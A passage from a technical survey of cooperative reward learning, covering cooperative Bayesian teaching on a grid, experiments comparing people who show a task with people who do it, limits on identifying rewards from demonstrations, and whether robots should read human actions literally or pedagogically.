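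*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* includes a small example with rewards. A grid has three rows and five columns, with possible goals A in the top left corner and B in the top right. The teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row, four steps from each goal, and can move left, up or right. Each entry of M is the discount factor raised to the remaining distance after the move. With a discount of 0.9:

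| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| Up | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Right | 0.590 | 0.729 |

The same table describes a noisily rational walker who loses one point per step and has β = −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Such a walker is close to random. The next table shows how a teacher of goal A moves first, at this and higher values of β, when both priors are uniform:

| β | Teacher | Left | Up | Right | Cooperative index |
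|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | Literal | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.288 | 0.504 |
| 0.105 | Cooperative | 0.368 | 0.333 | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| 1 | Literal | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.654 |
| 1 | Cooperative | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.693 |
| ∞ | Literal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| ∞ | Cooperative | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.833 |

Left and up are equally good for reaching A, but only left distinguishes A from B, so the cooperative teacher prefers left. At every finite β, it also moves right more often than the literal teacher, although moving right wastes two steps. This is because the uniform prior over data requires a third of all first moves to be to the right, and people who want B make only some of those moves. The cooperative teacher therefore teaches better but performs the task slightly worse.

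Cooperation has a tiny advantage at a discount of 0.9. The two indices differ only in the fourth decimal place, and both learners give A a probability of 0.552 after a move to the left. If the next move is up, the cooperative learner's belief rises to 0.553 and the ordinary learner's does not change. In the long run, cooperation would add 0.0147 nats per move and ordinary learning 0.0142, so either learner would need more than 300 moves to raise the odds a hundredfold. The goal is only four steps away, and reaching it settles the question. Here, the teacher's rationality matters far more than how deeply teacher and learner reason about each other.

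### Showing a task and doing it

People change their behavior when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compared people who performed a task with people who demonstrated it. In its model of showing, the demonstrator reasons one step beyond a literal learner, considering what an observer would infer from each trajectory and favoring those that make the true reward more probable to the observer.

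In the first experiment, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid. Those told to show a partner where the goal was took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal. The group showing a partner the goal also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

The second experiment is closer to learning values. Each of three tile colors could be safe or lose the player two points, giving eight possible reward functions, and 58 people either did the task or demonstrated it. The demonstrators visited a greater variety of colored tiles and stayed on them more. They also went back and forth between safe tiles, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10 for those who just did the task. They earned as many points as the others because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose points.

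A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better when demonstrators were trying to teach the task than when they were just doing it, even though the algorithm assumes that nobody is teaching. A learner can therefore benefit from a cooperative teacher without knowing that the teacher is cooperating.

### The list of trajectories

All these models need a list of the demonstrations the person could have given. On a grid with four moves at each step, there are about four million trajectories of 11 steps and about 10¹⁵ of 25 steps. Ho and colleagues kept their lists short by setting a maximum length, between 7 and 11 steps in the second experiment, and by dropping trajectories that a person simply doing the task would almost never produce. Some participants took more than 25 steps, and to include them, the researchers had to convert the model's trajectory probabilities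 into probabilities for single actions.

Full scaling makes the list matter even more because, with a uniform r, the teacher must use every listed trajectory equally often. Suppose that, in the grid with β infinite, the designer lists three equivalent ways of moving up as separate data. The teacher must then move up 60% of the time instead of a third, and the index falls from 0.833 to 0.7, although the person and the goals are the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, avoid a related distortion by treating actions with equivalent effects as one action.

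The number of possible reward functions can also grow exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features that are each either good or bad give about a million reward functions. Solving the cooperative game exactly is even harder. Fisac and colleagues reduce it to a kind of planning problem that is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

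Since one demonstration leaves doubt, the strongest guarantee about values comes from repetition. By the consistency theorem for SCBI, the learner's belief in the true reward function converges to 1, provided that no two columns are proportional, the agents' matrices match, the teacher tracks the learner's belief and both reason to the limit. The theorem uses one fixed matrix, so it describes repeated demonstrations from the same starting point. Within a single trajectory, the state changes after every move, and usually the matrix does too. (The grid is a convenient exception, because the matrix at a neighboring square is a rescaling of the first as long as all three moves are open.)

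Random matrices easily meet the requirement that columns be distinct, but rewards may not, because different rewards can produce the same behavior. *Potential shaping*, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. This lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so a noisily rational person behaves exactly as before. With γ = 0.9, a person might receive 4.5 points on entering a certain square, lose 5 on leaving it and lose 0.5 for each step spent there. After discounting, these amounts cancel, so nobody could tell from the person's behavior whether they existed.

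*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show exactly which differences between rewards demonstrations cannot reveal. For a fixed β, two rewards produce the same noisily rational behavior if and only if they differ by potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this kind to continuous states and actions.

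Mutual reasoning can't remove the ambiguity between two rewards with proportional columns, because scaling keeps the columns proportional and their cross ratios at 1. In SCBI, the learner can become certain that one of the two is true, but the odds between them never change. If they start equally likely, the learner's belief in the true one can't rise above 1/2.

Potential shaping is mostly harmless, because it also leaves the best actions unchanged for a robot with the same discount factor. Redistribution can matter when the robot's abilities differ from the person's. Suppose the person's action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. The person behaves the same way whether both outcomes have a reward of 1 or the first has a reward of 2 and the second 0. But for a robot that gets the first outcome three times in four, the action is worth 1 with the equal rewards and 1.5 with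 the unequal ones. Outcomes that the person could never bring about are a bigger problem, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about their value.

The ambiguity also depends on the assumed model of the person. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose preferences between an earlier and a later reward can change as time passes. If they anticipate such changes, a different set of reward transformations leaves their behavior unchanged. A robot that assumes ordinary discounting would be wrong about which rewards it can tell apart.

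### A true reward that is not on the list

The consistency theorem also assumes that one of the columns is correct. If someone in the kitchen wants hot chocolate, but the robot considers only black tea and tea with milk, watching them go to the fridge repeatedly will make it certain that they want tea with milk. It becomes certain only because black tea fits worse. Further trips would not reveal the mistake, because the robot's probabilities always add up to one across the options it considers.

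*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper doubt by drawing on Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher who argued that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If Berlin was right, people may have no true utility function for a robot to find. Even a robot that is uncertain about a person's utility function assumes that one exists.

This objection matters less for Sinkhorn scaling, which needs only a table of how well each action fits each hypothesis. A hypothesis could describe conflicting commitments. But the derivation with exp(βQ) needs a number for each action, and so does a robot that chooses actions by maximizing expected reward. A robot might therefore learn to recognize a person's values through Sinkhorn scaling without knowing how to act on them.

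### The robot's model of the person

Even with the right rewards, the agents' matrices match only if the robot also has the right β. If the person behaves as in matrix B and the robot overestimates β by a factor of two, the robot uses a cross ratio of 36 instead of 6. After the kettle is filled, it gives black tea a probability of 0.857, although black tea would be the right answer only 71% of the time. The cooperative index nevertheless rises from 0.588 to 0.650, because it increases with confidence in the likelier answer. A high index is therefore not enough when a robot must know how unsure to be, for example to decide whether to ask.

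In the grid, the cross ratio between left and right is 1.52 at a discount of 0.9 and 2.44 at 0.8. At a discount of 1 it is exactly 1, so the moves carry no information. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, the learner's discount was 0.1 above or below the teacher's. After two moves, the teacher's estimate of the learner's belief was less accurate for the cooperative pair than for the ordinary pair.

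Trying to fix such problems by fitting a better model to human behavior can make a robot's inferences worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows this with nine observations and two models of how people generate them. The model that predicts the observations better gives the true hypotheses a joint probability of 1/8, while the worse predictor gives them 4/27. The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the result, but this is due to a mistake in the exponent. The better predictor can do worse at inference because inference depends on comparing columns, whereas prediction concerns each column by itself.

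Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can work out the robot's belief or infer it from what the robot does, and they model errors as random noise in the person's choices. A systematic error is more dangerous because, as the previous section showed, a person who overestimates the robot's initial belief in the true reward can leave the robot permanently certain of the wrong one.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) doesn't require the person and the assistant to start with a shared table. They interact repeatedly until they have learned a nearly optimal joint code for turning private preferences into the assistant's actions. The learning algorithms are efficient and need no central coordinator, but the person, like the assistant, has to follow one of these algorithms.

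### Literal people and pragmatic robots

The last premise is that the person reasons about the robot to the limit. If people simply do the task, a robot that reads every action as a lesson will infer too much. Milli and Dragan analyze this with four agents. The literal person ignores the robot, and the literal robot assumes such a person. The pedagogic person teaches a literal robot, and the pragmatic robot assumes that it has a pedagogic person. (Milli and Dragan call this robot "pedagogic" too.) In any game where both agents receive the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows:

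1. pedagogic person, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot is the best reply to a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. When the robot is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one. A literal robot is the best reply to a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pragmatic robot. If the robot is going to misjudge the person, it is therefore safer for it to be literal.

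Milli and Dragan compared these models with people's behavior, using data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to teach. Even from the teachers, the literal robot inferred the right reward slightly more often than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. Mixing literal and pedagogic behavior in simulation lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's. So the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that the mixture didn't capture.

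Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They study how much a literal robot can learn from a perfectly rational person. Suppose an action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for a rival goal. After seeing it, the literal robot's belief in the true goal can't exceed

m · b / (m · b + k · b′)

where b and b′ are the prior probabilities of the two goals. On matrix A, filling the kettle is the only good move for black tea and one of two for milk, so the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and a robot that makes the likelier drink makes tea with milk whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, because the person has no action that would correct it.

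Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose one person in five wants black tea and everyone is perfectly rational, except that literal people choose at random between equally good moves. The robot then makes the right drink this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot reaches 80% accuracy by never making black tea. The pragmatic robot gives everyone a way to get what they want, but it misreads literal people who want milk and happen to fill the kettle. In this example, the pragmatic robot is more accurate overall when more than half of people are pedagogic. If 70% were, as in the tile experiment, it would be right 88% of the time. A designer who wants everyone to be able to correct the robot has reason to prefer the pragmatic one even in populations where it is less accurate.

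Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove that one round of mutual reasoning yields an optimal pair of strategies in games where each goal has its own best signals and sending them does not reduce the team's reward. On matrix A at λ = 1, the agents needed 50 rounds to reach an index of 0.99. One round is enough in the proof because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume a perfectly rational person, who exploits even the smallest advantage of one signal over another. When the prior for the true goal is below 1/3, that advantage can be so small that the β the person needs grows exponentially with how decisively they expect a literal robot to act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accompany the proof with calculations for a block-building task with two target shapes, but they do not test it with people.

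For games that meet these conditions, the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. It also detects when a game does not meet them, for example when one action is the best signal for two goals.

### Training people to teach

Most of this work changes the robot to suit the person. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, instead changed how people teach to suit the robot. They first simulated grasping and insertion tasks in which every demonstration succeeded. Robots trained on demonstrations that varied in path, contact angle or timing succeeded 70 percentage points less often on average than robots trained on consistent ones, so successful demonstrations can still teach badly.

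They recruited 20 people with no knowledge of robotics. Half practiced with visual cues in a headset that marked a good path, grip and speed, and half practiced without them. Everyone then gave 30 demonstrations per task with no cues. Robots that learned from the group trained with cues had a success rate 63 percentage points higher on handling blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task than robots that learned from the other group. Two months later, without further training, the group trained with cues was still ahead by 24 points on avoiding an obstacle and 39 points on handling fruit.

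The robots in this study copied actions and did not infer rewards, so the results don't test the theorems directly, but they are relevant to the assumption of common ground. The untrained participants completed every task but didn't know what this particular robot needed to see. The trained participants had learned this from cues that experts designed for the robot, and they could apply the skill to objects they had never practiced with.
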